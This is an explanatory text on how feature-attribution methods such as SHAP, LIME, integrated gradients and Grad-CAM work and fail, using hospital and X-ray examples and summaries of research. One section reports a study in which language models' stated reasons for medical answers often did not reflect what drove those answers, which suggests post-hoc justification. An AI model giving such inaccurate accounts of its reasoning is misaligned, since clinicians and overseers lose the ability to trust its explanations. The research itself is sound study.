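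In hospitals, attributions also depend on which patients are used for comparison. Suppose a score for the risk of deterioration adds one point for every ten heartbeats a minute and four points for each unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A patient has a pulse of 120 and a lactate of 3. On a general ward, where the averages are 80 and 1, her pulse gets an attribution of +4 and her lactate +8. In intensive care, where the averages might be 100 and 4, her pulse gets +2 and her lactate −4. Her lactate is therefore the main cause for alarm when she is compared with ward patients, but reassuring when she is compared with intensive-care patients. A nurse deciding whether to call for help on the ward needs the ward comparison, while a doctor deciding which patient can safely leave intensive care needs the intensive-care comparison. If the software draws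 its replacement values from training records that mix the two groups, it compares her with an average that represents neither group.

### An experiment with correlated features

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation between features disturbs attributions. They write in their own name, not the Bank's. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated, mostly weakly, in the other. The median absolute correlation in the second was about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

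They then trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which adds up many small decision trees) and a neural network on each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They compared the top ten features with the ranking implied by the weights that generated the data. A rank agreement of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Across 500 repetitions, the agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the agreement was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, replaced by features with little or no weight.

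These results suggest that attributions are an unreliable guide to what drives an outcome such as loan defaults. They are weaker evidence about whether attributions describe models correctly. Cickovic and Serafino's "true" ranking comes from the process that generated the data, but a model trained on correlated features may predict well while relying on different features from those in that process. An attribution that described such a model accurately would count as an error in their experiment. Comparing the attributions with the weights of the fitted linear regression would have helped to show whether departures from the true ranking came from the model or the attribution method.

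Cickovic and Serafino blame the methods' assumption that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues would presumably reply that the marginal version does not need this assumption, because it was never meant to approximate the conditional one. Both would agree that better conditional estimates are not the solution, though for different reasons. Cickovic and Serafino object on practical grounds, because conditional SHAP requires estimating how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of computation and is unreliable when there are many of them.

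Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one attribution per group. In the fever example, if the chart and the form count as one feature, that feature gets 0.5 in both the marginal and the conditional version, which removes the dispute about how to split the credit. This works only if the groups are roughly independent of one another. They admit that with many correlated variables, defining meaningful groups can become a research task of its own.

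### When retraining changes the ranking

In the fever example, the marginal attributions of the chart and the form could also swap if the hospital retrained its model. Nothing in the training data favors the chart over the form, so a different random start could produce a model that uses the form instead. Each patient's prediction would stay the same.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of features can fully escape this problem. The work is a preprint by three independent researchers, dated May 2026. It deals mainly with a feature's importance across all cases, usually the average size of its SHAP values, and with three properties that one might want a ranking to have:

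- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

The proof assumes that some features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, and that for any two of these, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose the perimeter of a cell nucleus is more important than its area in model A, and less important in model B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say perimeter. If the ranking is stable, perimeter also comes first for model B. But a ranking that is faithful to B has to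 put area first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

Caraker and colleagues describe the proof as deliberately simple. They checked it, along with some 300 other results, in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but it doesn't show that real models satisfy the premise. The argument for the premise is based on symmetry. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that predicts equally well, with the two importances swapped. A random training procedure should be equally likely to produce either model, so either feature is equally likely to rank higher.

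Real features are rarely interchangeable in this strict sense, so how often rankings flip is an empirical question. Caraker and colleagues retrained gradient boosting models many times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. The results for four pairs of features show that correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable:

| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | Order flips |
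|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Largest perimeter, largest area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast cancer | Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit | Income, debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit | Income, credit score | 0.98 | 0% |

The order is close to a coin toss only when the two features are also about equally important. In 32,581 real loans from the company Lending Club, the team found three correlated pairs but no instability, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. The preprint's more sweeping statements leave out this condition. In the introduction, the team says that income and debt-to-income ratio can each rank higher in about half of the retrained models, but in its own simulation their order flipped 8% of the time.

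Flips are nevertheless common. The team surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 models on each. In 52 of the datasets, or 68%, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than a tenth of the models. This does not mean that 68% of rankings are worthless, since a dataset with dozens of features counts even if only one pair flips this often. The preprint also gives two different figures for the survey's statistical power, 60% and 32%. Some of the breast cancer flips came instead from calculating the importances on different patients in each run. When the same test patients were used every time, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

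Switching off the random parts of training makes the software produce the same model every time, but only while the data stay the same. When the team switched them off and trained each model on a different 80% of the patients, the flips returned. A hospital that updates its model every year with new patients should expect flips too.

Explanations of individual decisions can also be unstable. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the team trained 25 models using five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal depended on which model the lender used.

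The conditional version gives exact copies of a feature equal credit, whichever one the model reads. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does not do the same for two features that are merely correlated, when they have equal effects on the outcome and symmetrical positions among its causes. They support this with experiments, but used a setting of the SHAP software that, as they acknowledge, does not exactly implement the conditional version.

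Their own remedy is to give up completeness and allow ties. The method, called DASH, works as follows:

1. Train about five models with different seeds and calculate each feature's importance in each model.
2. For each correlated pair, divide the average difference in importance by its standard error.
3. If the result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, treat the order as unreliable.
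4. For these pairs, train at least 25 models and average the importances. Report features that still cannot be separated as tied.

According to the preprint's summary, 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but this was true of one artificial dataset. On another, the rate fell from 16–19% to 3–4%, and for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data it was still 30%. Reducing that last rate to 5% would take about 120 models, according to the team's formula. The team reports no flips with 50 models, but it had trained only 50, so there may have been no second set to compare with the first.

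Even with enough models, the average describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, as Caraker and colleagues make clear, while a refused applicant wants to know why she was refused. They suggest that a lender could then cite income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors. A letter giving that reason would still hold after the model was retrained. But only one model scored her, and the CFPB commentary requires the factors that the lender actually considered. If that model relied on her income and hardly used the ratio, half of the reason in her letter would come from models that had no part in the decision.

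## Local approximations, gradients and heat maps

Shapley values compare a patient with other people, so they depend on who those people are. Another approach is to study how the model behaves close to the patient's own record, where even a complicated model may follow a simple rule. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is built on this idea. It works with any model that users can run, even if they cannot look inside it.

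### LIME, step by step

1. Describe the case in terms a person can follow, such as the words of a note, patches of similar pixels in an image, or ranges of a laboratory value.
2. Make several thousand altered copies of the case by deleting words, greying out patches or drawing new laboratory values at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Make each copy count less the further it is from the original.
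5. Fit an additive formula to the model's outputs, using only a handful of features.
6. Report the weights in that formula.

For the fourth step, Ribeiro and colleagues use the expression

$$\pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *D* is the distance between the original *x* and the copy *z*, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only near-identical copies count. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

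Suppose an emergency department's model reads one of two blood tests. If the patient has chest pain, it predicts a 40% risk when troponin (a sign of heart damage) is high, and 0% otherwise. If there is no chest pain, it ignores troponin and predicts 40% when creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) is high. A patient has chest pain and high values on both tests, so her risk is 40%. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible copies:

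| Chest pain | Troponin | Creatinine | Changes from the patient | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | High | 0 | 40 |
| Yes | High | Normal | 1 | 40 |
| Yes | Normal | High | 1 | 0 |
| No | High | High | 1 | 40 |
| Yes | Normal | Normal | 2 | 0 |
| No | High | Normal | 2 | 0 |
| No | Normal | High | 2 | 40 |
| No | Normal | Normal | 3 | 0 |

In this example, a feature's weight is the average risk of the copies that share the patient's value minus the average risk of those that don't, with closer copies counting more. The answer depends on how quickly a copy loses influence with each change:

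| Influence kept after each change | Troponin | Creatinine | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| 25% | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The model did not use this patient's creatinine. LIME still ranks it level with troponin when all copies count equally, because half of the copies have no chest pain and fall under the model's other rule. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that both LIME and Shapley values have this problem with models that switch between rules, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. If each finding is present in half of the comparison patients, the Shapley values here are 15 for troponin and 5 for creatinine. The 5 is defensible because a Shapley value accounts for the difference from an average that includes patients without chest pain. LIME's 20 for creatinine is harder to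 defend because LIME is meant to describe the model near this patient.

Chest pain gets a weight of zero at every width, although it determines which test the model uses. An additive formula cannot represent that dependence.

### How wide is the neighbourhood?

Making the neighbourhood as narrow as possible, as the last row of the table suggests, can leave LIME with nothing to compare. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained one prediction about a wine at three neighbourhood widths. At 0.1, every feature had a weight of zero, because almost all the influence fell on the original case and the formula had no variation to fit. The order of the features differed between 0.75, the software's setting, and 100.

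Even the sign of a weight can depend on the width. In one example from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the word "came" counts against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that a wider neighbourhood makes the results more repeatable but makes the formula match the model less closely near the case. Gaudel and colleagues found that a narrow neighbourhood could also give a poor match, so no simple rule gives the best width. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as debated.

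Most users probably keep the default. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out how LIME's default handles a table of numbers. The software divides each feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training cases. For each copy, it picks a range at random for every feature, ignoring any correlation between features, and measures distance by the number of features that have moved to a different range. According to their analysis, at the default width a copy that differs in every feature still has about half the influence of one that differs in none. In the example with three features, this corresponds to the 80% row, where creatinine comes close to troponin. The default explanation is therefore much less local than LIME's name suggests.

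The ranges also mean that two patients who fall into the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation. If a slight rise in a patient's lactate crosses a boundary, her explanation may change completely. However, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model the weights are proportional to the true ones, and that a feature the model never uses for anyone gets zero, apart from random variation.

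### Running LIME twice

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later tests show that its robustness depends heavily on the model and the number of copies. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one breast cancer prediction 100 times, using 1,000 copies and at most five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation.

Zhou and colleagues found much worse results with a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 24 hours of intensive-care records. The network had 600 inputs because it treated each hour's value of 25 measurements as a separate feature. For two patients, they ran LIME 20 times and compared the runs in pairs. Two runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. A doctor who reran LIME would therefore usually have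 seen a different main reason for the same prediction.

To make the ranking stable, Zhou and colleagues keep adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the order of the features would stay the same in a new draw. With up to 100,000 copies, the runs always agreed on the first three features. But repeatable weights can still describe the model badly, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a short additive formula may not suit a network of this kind.

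LIME is steadier with fewer features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 5,000 copies to explain a model that predicts income from 12 features. The typical correlation between the rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features were usually the same. KernelSHAP had an advantage in this comparison because it ran the model on up to 60,000 inputs per explanation. Patel also measured how well LIME's formula fitted the model. The formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the outputs near the case, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users this figure, which would help a doctor decide how much to trust the weights.

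### Slopes, and where they vanish

Software can measure a neural network's local behaviour without making any copies, by computing gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The software gets the gradients of all features at once by working backwards through the network. For a linear model, the gradients are the weights.

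A gradient describes only what happens at the exact point where the patient is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the resulting blind spot with a model that has a single feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, and then stays at 1. For a patient with *x* = 2, the gradient is 0 because a slightly higher or lower value would make no difference. Yet the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a risk score levels off once lactate is very high, the gradient would not show lactate's effect in the sickest patients.

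Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline *b* to the case *x*:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the case is 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

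Software approximates the integral by measuring the slope at a number of points. With five evenly spaced points at *x* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the attribution is 0.8, and with 101 points it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, and using more points if they don't.

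Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when both use the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the case has the values 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the case, the first number is the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it the entire attribution. The Shapley value gives each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have been revealed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

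Neither kind of gradient helps with decision trees, because their outputs change in steps and the slope between steps is zero, as Gaudel and colleagues note for random forests. Gradients are therefore mainly useful for images, text and other inputs to neural networks.

### Dark regions of an X-ray

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images because it contains no objects. But black carries information in an X-ray, where air looks dark and bone looks white. A pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), for example, appears as a dark area without the fine markings of normal lung.

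The formula multiplies a pixel's average slope by its difference from the baseline. A completely black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so its attribution is zero however strongly the network responds to it. A nearly black pixel with a brightness of 0.05 needs an average slope 16 times that of a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 to get the same attribution. If a network recognises a pneumothorax by its darkness, the map may leave the pneumothorax almost blank and highlight the bright edge of the collapsed lung instead.

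A white baseline instead hides the whitest areas, such as metal implants. Sarpong and Commey mention blurred images and samples from the training data as other possible references. Comparing the patient's X-ray with several from healthy people and averaging the results would at least make medical sense, although their ribs and hearts would not line up with hers.

Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. In their example retinal photograph, the attributions fell on visible lesions and were negative inside and positive around the border. They conclude that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. They show only one photograph and one baseline, so it is hard to know how much of this pattern comes from the network.

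### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Grad-CAM gives larger regions instead of single pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image its pattern occurs. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to more complex patterns such as parts of objects. The method works as follows:

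1. Run the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose the output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia, and calculate its gradient for every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture in colour.

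If *A^k* is feature map *k*, *y* is the score and *Z* is the number of cells in a map, steps three to five are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose a network has two maps of four cells each. One responds to haze and has a weight of 2 for pneumonia, while the other responds to clear lung markings and has a weight of −1.

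| Part of the image | Haze | Clear markings | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The heat map shows only one warm area, at the upper right. The lower left and lower right look the same to a doctor, although the network detected no pattern at the lower left and detected both some haze and stronger evidence of healthy lung at the lower right. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these values are likely to belong to other categories in the picture, such as the dog in a photograph of a cat and a dog. In a medical image, however, a doctor may want to see the evidence against a disease.

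The map is coarse because it comes from the network's last convolutional layer, which has a coarse grid. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had 14 by 14 cells. If an X-ray shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm wide, which is larger than many early lung tumours. Enlarging the map in the last step smooths the cells into rounded shapes but adds no detail, so the outline of a warm area does not reliably show the outline of a lesion. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them were much worse at distinguishing categories, and layers after the last convolutional one no longer record where anything is.

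Averaging the gradients loses further information. Each feature map gets a single weight for the entire image, even if haze raises the score over the lung but not over the heart.

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by a fine-grained gradient map. In their cat photograph, the result shows the cat's stripes as well as its position. It looks sharper, but the fine detail comes from a method that, used alone, produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog".

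### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through a network, but it passes down shares of the output instead of slopes. If a unit has a score of 10 to hand down and received 6 from one unit below it and 4 from another, those units get 6 and 4. This repeats layer by layer down to the pixels or other inputs, with rules designed to keep the total the same throughout. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can give different results for networks that are built differently but always produce the same output. They compare a network that subtracts 1 from the first input early on with one that subtracts it only at the end. For inputs of 3 and 1, both output 1. If the constant gets no share, proportional division gives the inputs 2 and −1 in the first network and 1.5 and −0.5 in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives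 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

### One radiograph and one set of blood tests

Suppose a convolutional network finds signs of pneumonia in a chest radiograph with a hazy patch at the bottom of one lung. Another neural network predicts a high risk of sepsis from a table of laboratory values. Its output rises with lactate up to a value of 4 and then levels off, and the patient's lactate is 5. The methods would return roughly the following:

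| Method | Radiograph | Laboratory values | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A few patches, each with a weight for or against pneumonia | Weights for ranges, such as "lactate above 2.5" | Whether the formula fits the model, and whether a second run would agree |
| Gradient | The pixels where a tiny change would move the score most | A slope for each test, with zero for lactate | What raised the score to its present level |
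| Integrated gradients | Points for each pixel, relative to a black image | Points for each test, including lactate, relative to the baseline values | What a different baseline would show |
| Grad-CAM | A warm area over the lower lung | Nothing, because an ordinary table has no spatial layout | What in the area mattered, and any evidence against pneumonia |
| Relevance propagation | A share of the score for each pixel | A share of the score for each test | Whether an equivalent network would give other shares |

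All five methods highlight regions of the radiograph without identifying a finding. A warm area over the lower lung would look the same whether the network had responded to the haze, the edge of the diaphragm or a tube crossing that area. Properties of the whole image are even harder to show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, which no selection of patches can explain. An X-ray model that relied on the image's overall exposure would present the same problem.

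The laboratory table avoids this problem because a doctor can interpret a feature such as "lactate". But one attribution score per test cannot show the effect of a combination, such as a high lactate with normal blood pressure. If the features include only the latest results, the attributions also cannot show whether the lactate is rising or falling.

### Clinical text and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number an attribution, and the sum is the token's attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the numbers to zero as a baseline. This does not correspond to any real text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. They tried the method on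 a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, and found that the name "charles" had become a signal for yes-or-no questions.

When a model writes text, each output token needs its own set of attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues computed these for a translation system and found, for example, that the German "und" depended mostly on the English "and". People can read the full table of attributions for a short translation, but a 200-token summary of a 1,000-token hospital note would produce 200,000 numbers, and somebody would have to decide how to condense them.

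Transformers also produce attention weights, which look like ready-made attributions. Each layer updates a token with information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. A large weight does not mean a large effect on the output, so colouring the words of a note by these weights can mislead. Suppose a token receives 90% of its information from "stable" and 10% from "sepsis", and the part of this information that affects the risk score is 0 for "stable" and 5 for "sepsis". The sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and all of it comes from "sepsis", despite its smaller weight.

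Sundararajan and colleagues made a related objection in 2017 about an older type of network that used attention alongside other mechanisms. A word could influence the output through any of them, so attention alone showed only part of its influence. The same is true of transformers, because each layer also carries information forward without using attention. After the first layer, each position holds information from several words, so a large weight on the position of "sepsis" may reflect information from neighbouring words. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word lowered the predicted risk. An attribution method can use attention weights, but it needs something else to connect them to the output.

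Methods that delete words measure effects on the output, but they have problems with medical notes. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. They used LIME to explain 20 predictions. The ten highest-ranked tokens for each often included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". When they filtered these out, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral" ranked highest.

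Filtering makes the list look more sensible, but it may also remove words the model used. In a medical note, "no" can reverse the meaning of the next word. Miok and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning can depend on context, and recommend attributions for whole phrases, such as "chronic kidney disease", instead of single tokens.

They also made 500 copies of an invented note by deleting words at random. The model put the probability of a long stay above 75% for 86 of them, including one that had lost the patient's breathlessness, the troponin result and most of the grammar. Miok and colleagues conclude that such copies distort the explanation, which is plausible because LIME fits its formula to the model's outputs for these broken texts. But the model was trained on patients with kidney stones and the invented note describes a patient with chest pain, so even the intact note differed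 from the training data. The paper does not report the model's prediction for the intact note, so it is hard to say how surprising the 86 high probabilities are.

It is also unclear whether the uninformative words come from LIME or from the model. Miok and colleagues attribute the words' high ranks to their frequency and position in the text. However, when the team deleted LIME's highest-ranked tokens one at a time, the model's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two, while random deletions had a weaker effect. This suggests that LIME had found at least some words that the model relied on. A model trained on fewer than 500 notes could well have learned to predict long stays from formatting and stock phrases. If so, an explanation full of underscores would be accurate.

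## Whether an attribution reports what the model does

An explanation can also look sensible and be wrong about the model. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine prints a small marker at the edge of each image. A network trained on the hospital's images learns to associate the marker with pneumonia. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition. A new patient has both the marker on her image and pneumonia. The network predicts pneumonia because of the marker, but the heat map highlights the haze in her lung.

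That map is plausible, since it highlights what an expert would point to, but it is not faithful, because the haze had no part in the prediction. The two properties can combine in four ways:

| The network used | The map highlights | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze in the lung | Lung | Yes | Yes |
| Marker at the edge | Edge | No | Yes |
| Marker at the edge | Lung | Yes | No |
| Haze in the lung | Edge | No | No |

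A radiologist who sees only the map would approve it whenever it highlights the lung, whatever the network used. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the prediction is correct for this patient. (A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction could be very useful, since it would show what caused the error.) Running the software twice doesn't help, because the map can be stable, highlighting the lung every time, and still not show what the network used.

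Grad-CAM can produce such a map even when it is programmed correctly. It colours the cells of a coarse grid near the end of the network, where each cell has taken in information from a much wider area than the patch of image it covers. A cell over the lung can therefore contain information from the marker.

Nobody can simply look up which features a large neural network relied on, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly.

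### Deleting the highest-ranked features

If an attribution is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should change the output a lot, and keeping only those features should change it very little. Researchers call the first change comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top features})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{the top features alone})$$

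Suppose a model reads a patient's note and predicts a 90% chance that she needs immediate care. Removing the three highest-ranked words lowers the prediction to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 60 points. Keeping only those three words lowers it to 85%, so sufficiency is 5 points. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied both tests to language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Some of the inputs were invented emergency notes, each with neutral sentences and one or two signs of how urgent the case was, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the notes also had an alarming but uninformative sentence, for example about a worried family. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the probability of the smallest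 model's original answer fell when the question was whether the patient needed immediate care. Each figure is an average over several cutoffs for the top words, from 1% to 50% of the note.

| How the words were ranked | Top words deleted | Only top words kept | Only top words kept, placeholders for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| LIME | 46 | −10 | −1 |
| KernelSHAP | 42 | −11 | 0 |
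| At random | 5 | 37 | 34 |

The rankings clearly contained information about the model, because deleting random words had little effect. The negative numbers are more surprising, because they mean the model was about ten points more confident with only the top words left than with the full note. Delaunay concludes that the neutral and alarming sentences lower the model's confidence. This is quite possible, and it would mean that a doctor who read only the highlighted words would see a more clear-cut case than the one the model was given. Attribution methods rank the words that support the answer highest, so a text made of those words leaves out the words that counted against it.

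But the effect almost disappeared when a placeholder replaced each missing word, so at least part of the effect seems to come from how the test removes words.

Neither kind of text resembles a real note. Deleting "68" from "blood pressure is 68/40" leaves a reading that no nurse would write down. A grey square over part of a lung produces an X-ray that no patient could have, and replacing the lactate of a patient in septic shock with an average value produces a set of blood tests that doctors would hardly ever see. The model was not trained on inputs like these. When its output drops, it may have lost important evidence, or it may be reacting unpredictably to a damaged input. Random deletions are a partial control because they also damage the input, but they mostly remove filler, while targeted deletions remove the nouns and numbers that the sentences need to make sense.

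The test also favours methods that work by deleting words. LIME and KernelSHAP calculate their attributions from how the model's output changes when words are deleted, and the test scores them the same way. A high score confirms that they can predict the effect of deletions, but both the attributions and the score come from the same kind of artificial text. Gradients describe how the model responds to tiny changes, so they could score lower and still be accurate.

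### Deleting the reasons a language model gives

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applies a similar test to the reasons that language models state in words. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several open ones, 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed in only 23.3% of cases. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), which the researchers take as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

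If the model's answer stays the same when a concept is removed from a case, that is weak evidence that the model did not use the concept. Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them would still reach that diagnosis with one missing. Similarly, the ward alarm that sounds for either fever or low blood pressure would still sound for a patient with both if one were removed.

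Changed answers are also ambiguous, because language models sometimes change their answers even when nothing is deleted. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times in its original wording, with a setting that makes the output vary. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, gave a different answer in about 27% of these runs, and 28% of its answers changed after deletions. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, the figures were 4% and 23%. If the deletion runs used the same setting, the deletions explain most of MedGemma's changes and perhaps none of OpenBioLLM's. This variation could also explain why wrong answers changed more often, since models' answers are likely to vary most on questions that are hard for them.

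It isn't always clear what to delete, either. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini is given the case of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and its stated reasons include DiGeorge syndrome. The syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as summarised, but Bolla and colleagues count it among the concepts whose removal changed the answer. They describe their score as a measure of how sensitive the output is, and make no claim about the model's internal workings.

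### Deleting and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that avoids the problem of strange inputs. It removes the highest-ranked features from all the training and test cases, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on cases with gaps, the test cases resemble its training data. If the attributions picked out informative features, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removals.

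Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the test now examines a different model. In the example of the hospital that records fever on both a chart and a form, the original model uses only the chart, so a faithful attribution attributes the prediction entirely to the chart. If the hospital deletes the chart and retrains, the new model uses the form and predicts just as well, so the attribution fails the test even though it was faithful. This is a serious problem with images, because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information.

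The new network can also learn from the shape of the gaps. For example, if the software blanks out a region shaped like a collapsed lung in every patient who has one, the network can use that shape to identify the condition. The test is therefore better at showing where the data contain information about the outcome than at showing how the first model used that information.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

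A heat map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing trained weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that they found many popular methods insensitive to this change and to training on shuffled labels, which leaves a network with nothing useful to learn.

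In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the test on eight methods, using two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They randomised the network layer by layer, starting from the output. A method passed if its maps from the original and fully randomised networks were less alike than maps of two different patients usually are. Five methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images.

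Plain gradients failed on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia, although the network design was the same. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the task. It also depends on the pass mark, which is easier to reach when different patients' maps closely resemble each other.

A method can fail the test even when its map is faithful. Even a random network responds to edges and bright areas, and in some pictures the object that matters is also the only thing with clear edges. A faithful map of the trained network would then look much like a map of the random one.

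*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports that resetting the last layer of two chest X-ray networks removed nearly all the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps. This shows that the maps depend on the networks' training, but they could still misrepresent what the networks use. Passing this kind of test proves little, because a program that coloured pixels at random would draw a different map each time and could also pass.

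### Planting a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. To test whether heat maps reveal the marker problem, they could add a marker to every pneumonia image in the training data. They would then add the same marker to X-rays of healthy people to confirm that it changes the predictions, and check whether the heat map highlights it.

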